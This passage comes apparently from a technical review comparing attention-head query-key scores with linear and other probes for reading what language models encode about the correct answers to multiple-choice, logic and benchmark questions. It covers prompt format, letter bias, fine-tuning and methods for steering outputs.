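| MMLU | 63.7 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| CosmosQA | 86.1 | 87.0 | 85.4 | 54.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| HellaSwag | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| HaluDialogue | 61.3 | 62.3 | 67.0 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 42.8 |

With five examples, the output of Llama 3.1 8B is more accurate on all four datasets than the query-key score was without examples. A single example raises its output accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8% to 60.7%. Since an example about one story doesn't show how a different story ends, most of the original gap probably came from the format. The examples also make PriDe work on Llama 2 7B, where it comes within a point of the query-key score on three datasets.

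HaluDialogue is the exception, with the score 4.7 points ahead of PriDe for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.7 points ahead for Llama 2 7B. Part of this lead may depend on the calibration labels, which don't give the answers to the test questions but do help to find a head that responds to whatever the dataset counts as the most suitable reply. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't use these labels. They averaged the scores of the 5% of heads that did best on word matching, after dropping any that got all the worked examples wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B with five examples, this reached 62.9% on HaluDialogue, compared with 62.3% for PriDe, so most of the lead disappeared without the labels.

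Plain instructions also improve the model's output. When Tulchinskii and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to select the correct answer, its output accuracy on HellaSwag averaged 51.7% over three wordings. In the instruction-tuned version, the output and the query-key score were within two points of each other on three datasets, but on HaluDialogue the output reached 57.1% and the score reached 69.7%. The tests used 1,000 questions per dataset. They didn't include PriDe, so letter bias may still account for some of the 12.6-point gap.

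Another test used eleven stranger instructions, which asked the model to imitate an emotion or play a character. The accuracy of the base model's output on HellaSwag fell to 33.2%. The query-key score reached 62.2% with a head chosen anew for each prompt, but only 47.8% with the head from the plain prompt. The score is less sensitive to a bad prompt than the output is, which is useful for evaluation, but these results don't rule out that a good prompt would bring out the same answers.

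Cloze prompting avoids option letters by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. Tulchinskii and colleagues compare it with the query-key score on four-option questions, but don't name the model they used. With no worked examples, accuracy on HellaSwag was 52% with cloze prompting and 38% with the query-key score. Cloze prompting was also two or three percentage points ahead on the other three datasets. With five examples, it was still ten points ahead on HellaSwag but two points behind on CosmosQA.

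On HellaSwag, this model's output therefore contains more usable information about the correct ending than the chosen head does. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the task depends mainly on whether a text continues consistently, which text probabilities measure directly. That is plausible, but if so, a gap between the query-key score and the letter answers on this dataset is weak evidence that the output lacks the answer. But cloze prompting isn't always better. Zheng and colleagues found that removing the option letters usually lowered accuracy.

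*Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier work on letter bias had examined only the first token, and compares the first-token answer with the written-out answer in instruction-tuned models. The output answer as defined here also uses only the letter probabilities, so a gap doesn't imply that the model would write the same wrong answer in a full sentence.

### Changing the label symbols

Tulchinskii and colleagues write that select-and-copy heads are "invariant to label symbols". If so, replacing the labels A, B, C and D with other symbols might disrupt the output but not the head. Their word-matching tests support this for the best heads of Llama 3 8B but not for those of Llama 2 7B. One head in layer 5 of Llama 2 7B did well with the symbols "$&#" but much worse with "ABCD" when the two extra options were missing.

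*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* uses questions about images to measure, for a set of copying heads, the difference between the highest and second-highest attention weights on the option labels. On the A-OKVQA dataset, this difference averaged 0.609 with lowercase letters, where accuracy was 87.5%, and 0.509 with Roman numerals, where accuracy was 86.2%. Across four sets of labels, the correlation between the attention difference and accuracy was 0.93. It was also 0.93 on a second dataset, V\*Bench, with Greek letter names as a fifth set.

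These correlations rest on only four and five data points, and they concern attention to the labels, not to the line breaks. One head could copy a letter less strongly when the symbols are unfamiliar while another still selects the right content. Even so, the image study and the Llama 2 results together make invariance a poor general description of these heads. A direct test would keep the head fixed and compute its score at the line breaks on real questions with several sets of labels.

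The same study found a much larger format effect in tokenisation. Some tokenisers merge an opening bracket and the letter after it into one token, so the letter is not a separate token. In prompts where this happened, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, was 43.4 points lower on the same questions and answers, while that of Qwen2.5-VL was 0.9 points higher. A model's answers can therefore be very inaccurate for reasons unrelated to what it represents about the subject.

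### Fine-tuning and written reasoning

Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset and tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. Without worked examples, the model's output was 49.3% accurate on MMLU, 86.3% on CosmosQA and 92.3% on HaluDialogue, which was 0.5, 2.3 and 1.8 points higher than the query-key score's accuracy. On HellaSwag, the query-key score was more accurate, at 39.3% compared with 35.2% for the output.

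Fine-tuning raised the output on HaluDialogue to 92.3% and the query-key score from about 37% to 90.5%. If it had only taught the later layers to pass on what the original head had selected, the output should have risen to about 37%. The training must have changed what the heads respond to, perhaps by teaching the model regularities in how the dataset's wrong replies are written. The improvement therefore doesn't measure what the original model represented.

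The fine-tuned model gives an unusually clear example of a gap caused by format. Adding one worked example to the HaluDialogue prompt lowered the output's accuracy from 92.3% to 47.4%, but the query-key score's accuracy fell only to 85.8%. With the example in the prompt, an attention head still separates right from wrong replies on many questions where the output is wrong. The model can output this information, since it answers correctly far more often without the example. On HellaSwag, adding an example instead raised the output's accuracy to 71.6%.

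Written reasoning gives the model more computation as well as a different format. In the study by Obozov and colleagues, reasoning raised the output accuracy of Qwen3 14B on MMLU-Pro from 15.4% to 44.0%, close to the 45.0% that the query-key score reached without reasoning. The model may have worked out those answers while writing, so its later output doesn't prove that it had them at the start. But the query-key result suggests that a head could already select about as many correct options before any reasoning.

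This is some of the strongest evidence that the score finds more than the immediate output shows, if the output measurements are sound. An accuracy of 15.4% is only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another model trained to reason, reached 16.6% immediately and 35.2% after reasoning, while the accuracy of its query-key score stayed close to 49%. After reasoning, its output was less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter version's. The Qwen3 models showed the same pattern, so the doubts about the prompt and the answer extraction apply to both families. The paper is short and apparently unreviewed, and it doesn't test PriDe or worked examples. On its variant of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the score was at most 7.7 points more accurate than the immediate output, and it was slightly less accurate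 for one of the eight models.

### Which errors the head corrects

The comparisons so far use overall accuracy, but the premise concerns the questions that the output gets wrong. Tulchinskii and colleagues report these separately for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without worked examples. The last two columns below follow from their counts, and all figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Only the score is right | Only the output is right | Output errors that the score corrects | Correct outputs that the score gets wrong |
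|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.0 | 6.1 | 24.3 | 9.0 |
| CosmosQA | 8.6 | 2.6 | 47.7 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 5.9 | 5.3 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| HaluDialogue | 15.1 | 6.4 | 33.1 | 11.8 |

On MMLU, the model's output was wrong on 32.8% of questions. The query-key score was right on 24.3% of those questions, or 8.0% of the total. Tulchinskii and colleagues treat such cases as a direct test of whether the model loses the right answer before its final decision.

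Random guessing among the four real options would correct 25% of the errors, or 33.3% if the guesser excluded the model's original answer. Only the CosmosQA result, 47.7%, is clearly above both rates. The MMLU result is slightly below 25%, and the HellaSwag and HaluDialogue results are just below 33.3%.

This comparison is only arithmetic on the published percentages, and it understates the head's performance in one respect, because the head's answers are read without knowing which outputs are wrong. Random guessing would also get three quarters of the correctly answered questions wrong, while the head gets only 3% to 12% of them wrong. A fairer baseline would copy the model's output but switch at random to another real option on 9.0% of the MMLU questions. It would lose as many correct answers as the head does but correct only about 3% of the errors, far fewer than the head corrects.

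The figures of 25% and 33.3% also assume that the output was one of the four real options. If it was "I don't know", four possible answers remain instead of three. The table also doesn't show how often the head repeats the output's wrong choice. If the head did so on half the MMLU errors, it would be right on nearly half of the others, well above a third.

A random copying error is too easy a standard, however, because models make many of their mistakes on questions where two options are almost equally probable. Ok and colleagues found that answers change with the order of the options mainly on such questions. Any second reading that varies a little from the output would disagree with it on these questions, and would sometimes be right. The heads' selections show a similar uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, up to 22 of the 28 heads in a late layer select the right option on a correctly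 answered question. On a wrongly answered one, no more than about half the heads in the last third of the network select the same option. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that the model mostly fails to settle on an answer, rather than forming a clear correct answer that later layers replace.

The query-key score is significantly more accurate on three datasets, but on HellaSwag the difference could be chance ($p=0.056$). A significance test can show that one method is more accurate than another, but not that the output probabilities lacked the information. To show that, researchers would have to apply PriDe or reorder the options, then count how many of the same errors this corrects. If it corrected the same 47.7% of the CosmosQA errors, the head would have added no information that the output couldn't provide.

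## The two readings as formulas, and designs that combine them

Like a linear probe, the query-key score is a linear function of the option's hidden state, but it uses a different direction for each question. This follows from substituting the definitions of query and key into the score.

### A new direction for each question

Let $x_N$ be the hidden state at the final colon and $x_t$ the one at the line break after an option, both at the start of the head's layer and after normalisation. Since $q_N=W_q x_N$ and $k_t=W_k x_t$, the score is

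$$S=q_N^\top k_t=x_N^\top W_q^\top W_k\,x_t=w(x_N)^\top x_t,\qquad w(x_N)=W_k^\top W_q\,x_N$$

A linear probe computes $w^\top h+b$ with the same $w$ for every question. The query-key score has the same form within one question, because $x_N$ is the same for all the options. The model computes a new $x_N$ for each question, so the direction changes between questions.

Suppose hidden states have three numbers, keys have two, and the key matrix copies the first two numbers of the hidden state. With the query (2, 1), the direction is (2, 1, 0), and an option with hidden state (0.5, 1, 3) scores 2. If the next question produces the query (−1, 1), the direction is (−1, 1, 0), and the same hidden state scores 0.5.

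With position encoding, the direction becomes $W_k^\top R_{t-N}^\top W_q\,x_N$, which depends on the distance between the option and the colon. The attention score therefore uses a different direction for each option, while the query-key score uses the same direction for all of them.

Part of this direction may be the same for every question. If $\bar x$ is the average of $x_N$ over many prompts, the score splits into two terms:

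$$S=w(\bar x)^\top x_t+w(x_N-\bar x)^\top x_t$$

The first term is an ordinary linear probe, except that its weights come from the model's training rather than from labelled answers. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the hidden states that correspond to recognisable properties. On a multiple-choice question, a constant term on the query side made certain heads attend more to correct answers, and this effect was stronger when the context indicated that the model had to choose an option.

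A researcher could test how much of a head's accuracy comes from the constant part by replacing every $x_N$ with the average and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy stayed the same, the head would be a fixed linear probe built into the model. Tulchinskii and colleagues don't report this test.

### What the labels can contribute

A claim of hidden knowledge requires the reading's success to come from the model, not the labels. The correct answers to the 500 calibration questions are spread evenly over four letters, so the labels contain 1,000 bits of information. Choosing one of 1,024 heads uses at most 10 of those bits. Tulchinskii and colleagues also compared five ways of representing an option, and choosing among them adds at most 2.3 bits.

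A linear probe on the same model, with its 4,096 weights and a constant, can usually memorise up to 4,097 true–false labels. By contrast, each of the 1,024 heads gives one complete list of answers, which the model determines before the researcher looks at any labels. The researcher uses the labels only to choose one of these lists, which takes ten bits of information, and cannot use them to correct individual answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the heads at once, there is at least a 95% probability that no head's accuracy on 500 random calibration questions exceeds its true accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

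A researcher using these labels can still select a head for the wrong reason. Suppose one head favours the option most closely associated with the words of the question and gets 62% of the calibration questions right, while another responds to correctness and gets 60%. The researcher will choose the first. Its answers do come from the model, but they reflect association rather than truth. A small label budget doesn't prevent this mistake, because picking this head takes no more information than picking the other. As with a probe, the researcher needs questions on which association and truth conflict.

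### Cases that only one reading can solve

A probe can use any direction in the hidden state, but a head's score can use only some of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rank of the matrix $W_q^\top W_k$ is no higher than the number of components in a key. In Llama 3.1 8B, a key therefore depends only on a subspace of at most 128 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional hidden state.

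In the example with three numbers, let the third be 1 for a true option and −1 for a false one. Madonna's hidden state is (0.3, 0.5, 1) and Whitney Houston's is (0.3, 0.5, −1). The key matrix copies only the first two numbers, so both singers have the key (0.3, 0.5) and get the same score for any query. A probe with the weights (0, 0, 1) separates them.

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has eight key matrices, which together read at most 1,024 dimensions. The option's hidden state could therefore change in at least 3,072 independent directions without affecting any query-key score in the layer. A head in another layer may read the information in those directions if it persists there, and the value matrices and the feed-forward part may also use it. So if the query-key score fails to find information, that doesn't show that the model ignores it.

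The reverse case arises when the right answer depends on a match between question and option. Suppose the options are an elephant and a mouse, and the question asks either which is heavier than a horse or which is lighter. Let $s_q$ be 1 for "heavier" and −1 for "lighter", and let $s_o$ be 1 for the elephant and −1 for the mouse. The product $s_q s_o$ is 1 for the right animal and −1 for the wrong one. A head whose query contains $s_q$ and whose key contains $s_o$ computes this product.

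A linear probe on both hidden states can compute only a sum, $\alpha s_q+\beta s_o+c$. The scores of the two right combinations (heavier and elephant, lighter and mouse) add up to $2c$, and so do those of the two wrong ones, so the right combinations can't both score higher than both wrong ones. For each question, the term $\alpha s_q$ is the same for both animals, so the probe either scores the elephant higher for both questions or scores the mouse higher for both. In general, adding the question's hidden state to a linear probe's input never changes how the probe ranks the options.

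### Whether the option already contains the match

The second case assumes that the option's hidden state contains only facts about the animal. But in the usual prompt the question comes first, and Wong and colleagues' line-break probes suggest that earlier layers may already have stored the match in that hidden state.

Kamath and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a question that asks what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. They found features for "correct answer" on the tokens of the 1945 option and attributed the model's attention to that option to these features. To test this explanation, they weakened the features there and added them to one of the wrong options, and report that these interventions confirmed the mechanism.

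When the options come before the question, the hidden state after "1945" can't depend on what the question asks. If a model also does well in this order, a stored signal can't be the whole explanation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, compares the two orders in Llama 3 models. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was right 98.6% of the time with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. Nearly the same heads accounted for 80% of the direct contribution to the correct answer in both orders. Two smaller models showed the same overlap on simpler tasks.

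The post examined heads only in combinations of model and task where accuracy was at least 90% in both orders. This excludes cases where a model seems to depend on having the question first. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one of the four tasks fell from 91.6% to 55.2% when the options came first. The post also acknowledges that the same heads could match a stored signal in one order and compare meanings in the other.

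The hidden state at the colon may also already contain the match. The colon follows both the question and the options, so the model can work out the answer there before the head computes its query. Lee and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the query already encodes the item that the head then retrieves. A query-key score would pick Madonna whether the head compares the question with the options, Madonna's hidden state already contains a "correct" signal, or the colon's hidden state already contains "Madonna". Presenting the options first would rule out the second situation but not the third.

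### Good heads with the same keys

In Llama 3.1 8B, four consecutive heads share each set of keys. Heads 0 to 3 use the first set, heads 4 to 7 use the second, and so on. If a set of keys separates right options from wrong ones, several of its four heads might do well.

Tulchinskii and colleagues list 17 heads that were among the top 5% on all four datasets. Eleven of them share their keys with another head on the list, including heads 0 to 2 and heads 20 to 23 in layer 14. The list contains 11 pairs of heads with the same keys, compared with an expected 3.4 if the listed heads were placed at random within their layers. Eight of the heads are in layer 14, and eight heads chosen at random from the 32 there would contain as many pairs as these do only about once in 2,000 draws. The 30 best heads on English word matching contain 14 pairs, compared with an expected 4.9.

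Llama 2 7B is a useful comparison because each of its heads has its own keys. If its heads are divided into the same blocks of four, the ten best heads on English word matching include one pair that shares a block, where chance would give 1.2. The nine heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues list as best on real datasets include two such pairs, against 0.9 by chance. These counts are small, but neither shows an excess comparable to the one in Llama 3.1 8B.

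Shared keys therefore probably explain why good heads in Llama 3.1 8B often come in adjacent groups. They don't explain why so many are in the same layer, since the good heads of Llama 2 7B are also concentrated in layer 14. Good keys also aren't enough to make a head good, because head 3 of layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B has the same keys as heads 0 to 2 but isn't on the list.

Another reason for the concentration may be that heads in a layer have similar keys even when they don't share them. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a weighted combination of five other heads' keys explains, on average, 76% of the variation in a head's keys. Before training, one head's keys explain less than 5% of the variation in another's. In OLMo-2, another open model, the best predictors of a head's keys shifted during training to heads in the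 same layer. But the small part of a key that separates Madonna from Whitney Houston could be in the 24% of the variation that the other heads don't explain.

Agreement between heads' query-key scores is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. If heads 20 to 23 of layer 14 all give Madonna the highest score, an error in their shared keys would affect all four, so they are not independent readings.

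### What one score may add together

A query-key score is a single number, but a head can match several properties at once. Lee and colleagues developed a way to separate them. For each query $q$, they choose one key $k^+$ that matches it in a certain property and another key $k^-$ that doesn't, while holding other properties constant. They multiply every component of the query by every component of each key, average over many examples, and subtract:

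$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^\top\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^\top\right]$$

The resulting matrix isolates the part of the query–key match due to this property. A singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength, shows how many dimensions the property takes up.

They first applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up one dimension. Another experiment used nine statements such as "the jam is in Box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. The heads found the box both by the statement's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, and by the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. When Lee and colleagues swapped both components between the key of the right box and that of another box,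 most of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect.

In a query-key score, an option's place in the list, which can enter the keys even without the rotation, might likewise outweigh its content. Suppose that Madonna gets 2.0 for content and 0.3 for her place in the list, and Whitney Houston gets 1.4 and 1.2. Houston wins by 2.6 to 2.3, although the content match favours Madonna. Because the score is linear in the query, researchers can split it in this way:

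$$S=q_{\text{order}}^\top k_t+q_{\text{content}}^\top k_t+q_{\text{rest}}^\top k_t$$

In one example from the box task, the order component gave some weight to one wrong box, and the content component gave some to another. Part of the scores remained unexplained, which isn't surprising because the two properties take up at most 13 of the head's 128 dimensions.

Separating the components becomes harder when a head has too few dimensions for everything it matches. Lee and colleagues trained small heads with 8 or 16 dimensions to match two properties of known size. The method usually recovered both properties when they fit in the head together. Otherwise, the head stored them in overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*, and part of one property in the query interacted with part of the other in the key. If a select-and-copy head stored the meaning and length of options this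 way, a long option could raise the score just as a fitting one does.

Lee and colleagues do not establish how often this happens in large models. Their method also requires researchers to specify the property in advance, so they can use it to test whether option length contributes to a score but not to list everything that does.

### Designs between the two

The simplest extension of the query-key score uses several heads instead of one. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selects 16 heads of Qwen3 4B using 1,000 labelled examples, and scores a passage by these heads' total attention from the question to the passage. Choosing 16 of 1,024 heads would take at most about 116 bits of information from the labels, still far less than a probe can take. Unlike the query-key score, this design uses the heads' actual attention and covers every token in the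 passage instead of a single line break.

A *bilinear probe* keeps the form of the query-key score but learns the matrix from labelled examples:

$$S=x_N^\top M\,x_t$$

It can solve the elephant-and-mouse case, and it isn't limited to the dimensions that some key matrix reads. But $M$ has 16.8 million entries for Llama 3.1 8B. Even a version with only one direction on each side has 8,192 parameters, twice as many as a linear probe, so the researcher again has to rule out that its success comes from training on the labels. According to Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) used such probes to study how vision models connect the parts of an image that belong to the same object.

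A researcher can also learn the directions from labels but use the model's own matrix. In a study that Lee and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined how a model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. They used linear probes to locate two quantities in the hidden states, the line width and the number of characters so far, and then showed that the two interact in the space where heads compare queries and keys. The same approach could test whether a head reads the direction found by a truth probe. If $\theta$ is that direction and $W_k\theta$ is close to zero, the head's keys don't contain it.

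*Propositional probes*, which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, both classify single tokens and compare tokens with each other. One set of probes identifies what each token stands for, such as an occupation or a country. A similarity measure between hidden states then determines which of these belong together, producing statements such as "the nurse lives in Singapore". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) tests its own measure of which words belong together on a text that implies a CEO is a woman. The text gives the CEO's country of residence and then the sex of the person living there. A reading that followed the stereotype would connect the CEO with "male", but the paper reports that its measure captures the connection the text implies.

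*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an earlier probe that also has two inputs. The language model itself encodes a candidate statement about a beaker's contents, and the probe compares this encoding with the average hidden state of the words that first described that beaker. Since only one statement about each beaker can be true, the probe picks the best candidate, much as the query-key score picks one of several options.

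An *attention probe* borrows the attention formula but replaces the model's query with a learned vector $u$, which is the same for every prompt. A second learned vector $v$ determines what the probe reads from each token:

$$z=\sum_t a_t\,v^\top x_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{u^\top x_t}}{\sum_j e^{u^\top x_j}}$$

The researcher doesn't have to choose which token to read in advance, because the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Although its query is fixed, the probe can match a question with an option to a limited extent, because the division in the softmax makes each token's contribution depend on the weights of the others. Suppose the probe reads the question about the horse together with one animal at a time. Before the division, the question has a weight of 1, the elephant 3 and the mouse 1. The question has a value of −1 for "heavier" or 1 for "lighter", and both animals have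 a value of 0. The elephant then scores higher for "heavier" (−1/4 against −1/2), and the mouse scores higher for "lighter" (1/2 against 1/4).

The probe therefore ranks the right animal first for both questions, which a linear probe can't do. But no single cut-off separates its right answers (−1/4 and 1/2) from its wrong ones (−1/2 and 1/4), and other choices of $u$ and $v$ don't help. Someone who used this probe only to classify single answers as true or false would conclude that it fails, even though it ranks both pairs of options correctly.

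## Both methods on the same tasks: multiple choice, logic and long documents

No published study seems to have trained a linear probe and computed a query-key score for the same model, questions and labels. The closest is *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, which examines both the hidden states and the attention patterns of models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. But attention patterns already include the effects of position encoding and softmax, and bracket sequences are very different from questions about films or history. The evidence on ordinary questions comes from separate studies, whose results may differ because of the model, prompt or labels rather than the method.

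### Linear probes for the correct option

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict which option is correct. Their probe doesn't score one statement at a time. It takes a single hidden state $x_N$, at the end of the prompt, and computes a number for each place in the list of options:

$$z_i=w_i^\top x_N+b_i$$

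The query-key score is also linear in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but its direction comes from the key of the option:

$$S_i=q_N^\top k_{t_i}=(W_q^\top k_{t_i})^\top x_N$$

The probe has one fixed direction for "first option", another for "second option", and so on, so it can get the singer question right only if the hidden state at the colon already indicates that the second option is correct. A head compares the content of that hidden state with the key of each option, so it can find the correct option even if the hidden state contains only "Madonna".

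Park and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on eleven datasets. To reduce the effect of letter bias, they tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly. They trained a second probe of the same form, the *prediction probe*, to predict the option the model would choose. From the layers where this probe was at least 85% accurate, they used those where the probe for the correct option did best.

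The table shows the six datasets on which they then tried to repair the output. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, which they divided into algorithmic and language tasks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and in about half of its questions the text doesn't give enough information, so the right option is "undetermined". All figures are accuracies in percent, and "repaired" means the output after a change to six layers:

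| Dataset | Llama output | Llama probe | Llama repaired | Qwen output | Qwen probe | Qwen repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 51.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| BBH, language | 59.6 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 58.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
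| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.5 |

The other five datasets mostly test knowledge, and the probe gained almost nothing on them. It was 0.2 points better than the output for both models on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and 0.6 points worse for Llama on the social sciences. Its largest gains were on the humanities, at 2.6 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. The phrase "the model knows but does not say" therefore fits these results worst on the questions that most plainly test knowledge.

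On TruthfulQA, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the output's is large enough to rule out lucky guessing. Llama's output was wrong on 43.3% of the prompts, and the probe and the output chose the same option on 62.1%. Together with the two accuracies, these figures mean the probe corrected between 45% and 66% of the errors. Someone who knew the output was wrong and guessed among the other options would correct 33%. For GSM8K, the same calculation gives a range of 6% to 37%, so the probe may have done no better than such a guesser.

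It is harder to tell whether the probe's success comes from the model or from the probe's training labels. On the BBQ questions, Llama chose "undetermined" in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. But "undetermined" is the right answer in about half of the training labels, so a probe could learn to choose it more often without detecting anything the model represents about a particular question. Probes trained on one dataset rarely helped much on another. Those trained on TruthfulQA raised the agreement between Llama's output and the probe on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points, compared with 15 to 22 points for probes trained on the BBQ age questions.

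A useful control would be to train a classifier on the same labels using only the model's scores for the options. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on a task with 25 candidate answers. It compared a classifier trained on the final hidden state with one trained on the 25 scores from which the model computes its output. On the questions that a late version of the model got wrong, it found no advantage for the hidden state, though with only 20 training examples per answer it could easily have missed a modest one. If a classifier could predict most of the right answers on TruthfulQA from the four option scores alone, the probe's 20-point lead would mean that the output contains the answer but needs recalibrating.

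#### Writing the probe's answer into the model

To repair the output, Park and colleagues change the hidden state while the model runs. They call the method KAPPA. Let $z_{\text{know}}$ be the numbers from the probe for the correct option, $z_{\text{pred}}$ those from the prediction probe, and $W_{\text{pred}}$ the prediction probe's weights. The new hidden state is

$$h'=h+W_{\text{pred}}\,(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}})^{-1}\,(z_{\text{know}}-z_{\text{pred}})$$

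This is the smallest change that makes the prediction probe give the same numbers as the probe for the correct option. Suppose a question has two options, and the prediction probe gives them 2 and 1 while the probe for the correct option gives them 0.5 and 1.5. After the change, the prediction probe also gives 0.5 and 1.5, so it now favours the second option. In the experiments, the researchers multiplied the target numbers by 30 when they changed one layer and by 10 when they changed three or six layers.

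For Llama on TruthfulQA, the repair recovered 16.8 points of the 19.6-point accuracy gap between the output and the probe. For Qwen, it recovered 5.3 of 21.3 points. A simpler method, which adds the same vector to the hidden state for every question, raised Llama's accuracy by 5.6 points, from 56.7% to 62.3%. So the size of the gain depends on what the probe reads for each question and not just on pushing the model in a generally better direction. But the repair doesn't show where the answers came from, because it passes on whatever the probe learned from its labels.

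Park and colleagues explain the gap by the angle between the two probes' directions, which in late layers is nearly a right angle, about the same as between random directions. Across eight datasets, a larger angle went with more disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen result could be chance ($p=0.106$). A right angle doesn't by itself mean that the model stores two different answers. If a hidden state contained the same number twice, as $(s,s)$, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be at right angles and would always agree.

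The GSM8K results also show how much a probe can miss. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 91.6% of the problems when it could write out a solution without seeing any options, but on 47.8% when it had to choose an option. The probe was right on 50.3%. The model has to write out its solution to solve most of these problems, so a linear probe could find little information about the right answer at the end of the multiple-choice prompt.

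When a model reasons in writing, it also matters which tokens a probe can use. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answers, right or wrong, that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, gave on a corrected version of MMLU. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, predicted the model's answer 88.0% of the time, and a linear probe only 31.9%. The linear probe did slightly better than chance only in the later layers and towards the end of the text. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance. No probe could learn to predict the answers from random labels, however much computing it did, so this result doesn't show, as the paper concludes, that the real probe reads information out rather than computing the answer itself.

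#### The comparison on MMLU

MMLU is the only dataset that Park and colleagues have in common with *Listening to the Wise Few*, the main study of the query-key score. Both used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Linear probe | Query-key score |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | instruction-tuned | base model in the main tests |
| What the method reads | hidden state at the end of the prompt | query at the end of the prompt, keys after the options |
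| Labelled prompts | 9,800 to 15,000 for training in each subject group, and more for choosing layers | 500 |
| What the labels determine | 16,388 numbers per layer and the choice of layer | the choice of one head |
| Options | four | six, two of them never correct |
| Prompt | the most balanced of 32 formats | one plain format |
| Order of the options | several orders for each question | one order in the main test |
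| Gain over the output, in points | −0.6 to 3.4 | 4.4 |

The larger gain for the query-key score is weak evidence about the methods, because its baseline was a base model with a plain prompt. When the same researchers tested the instruction-tuned version with explicit instructions, the score and the output were within two points of each other on MMLU. So with a suitable model and prompt, neither method finds much on MMLU that the output lacks. A query-key test would be most informative on TruthfulQA and BBQ, because the probes gained so much there. A head chosen on word matching would be especially useful, because "undetermined" is so often the right option and word-matching labels contain no information about that.

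### The query-key score as a test of logic

*Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment* (Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2025) applies the query-key score to true-or-false questions. Most come from PrOntoQA-OOD, a dataset about invented creatures, so a model can't rely on what it knows about real ones. In one example, Polly is an impus, every impus is a shumpus, every shumpus is a numpus, every numpus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is opaque. The statement to judge, "Polly is opaque", is false, but the paper prints the example with the answer "true".

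In a multiple-choice question, a head compares one query with several keys. Here it compares two queries, at the words "true" and "false", with one key, at the line break after the statement. The head's answer is "true" if

$$q_{\text{true}}^\top k_s>q_{\text{false}}^\top k_s,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad (q_{\text{true}}-q_{\text{false}})^\top k_s>0$$

Let the queries be (1.2, 0.5) for "true" and (0.4, 0.9) for "false", so that their difference is (0.8, −0.4). A statement with the key (1, 1) gets 0.4, and the head answers "true". A statement with the key (0.3, 1) gets −0.16, and the head answers "false". Since $k_s=W_k x_s$, the same rule in terms of the statement's hidden state is

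$$w^\top x_s>0,\qquad w=W_k^\top W_q\,(x_{\text{true}}-x_{\text{false}})$$

This is almost a linear probe. The direction $w$ depends on the difference between the hidden states at two words that follow the same text. Every question uses the same two words, so much of this difference is probably constant. To the extent that it is, the head applies one fixed direction to every statement, as a probe does.

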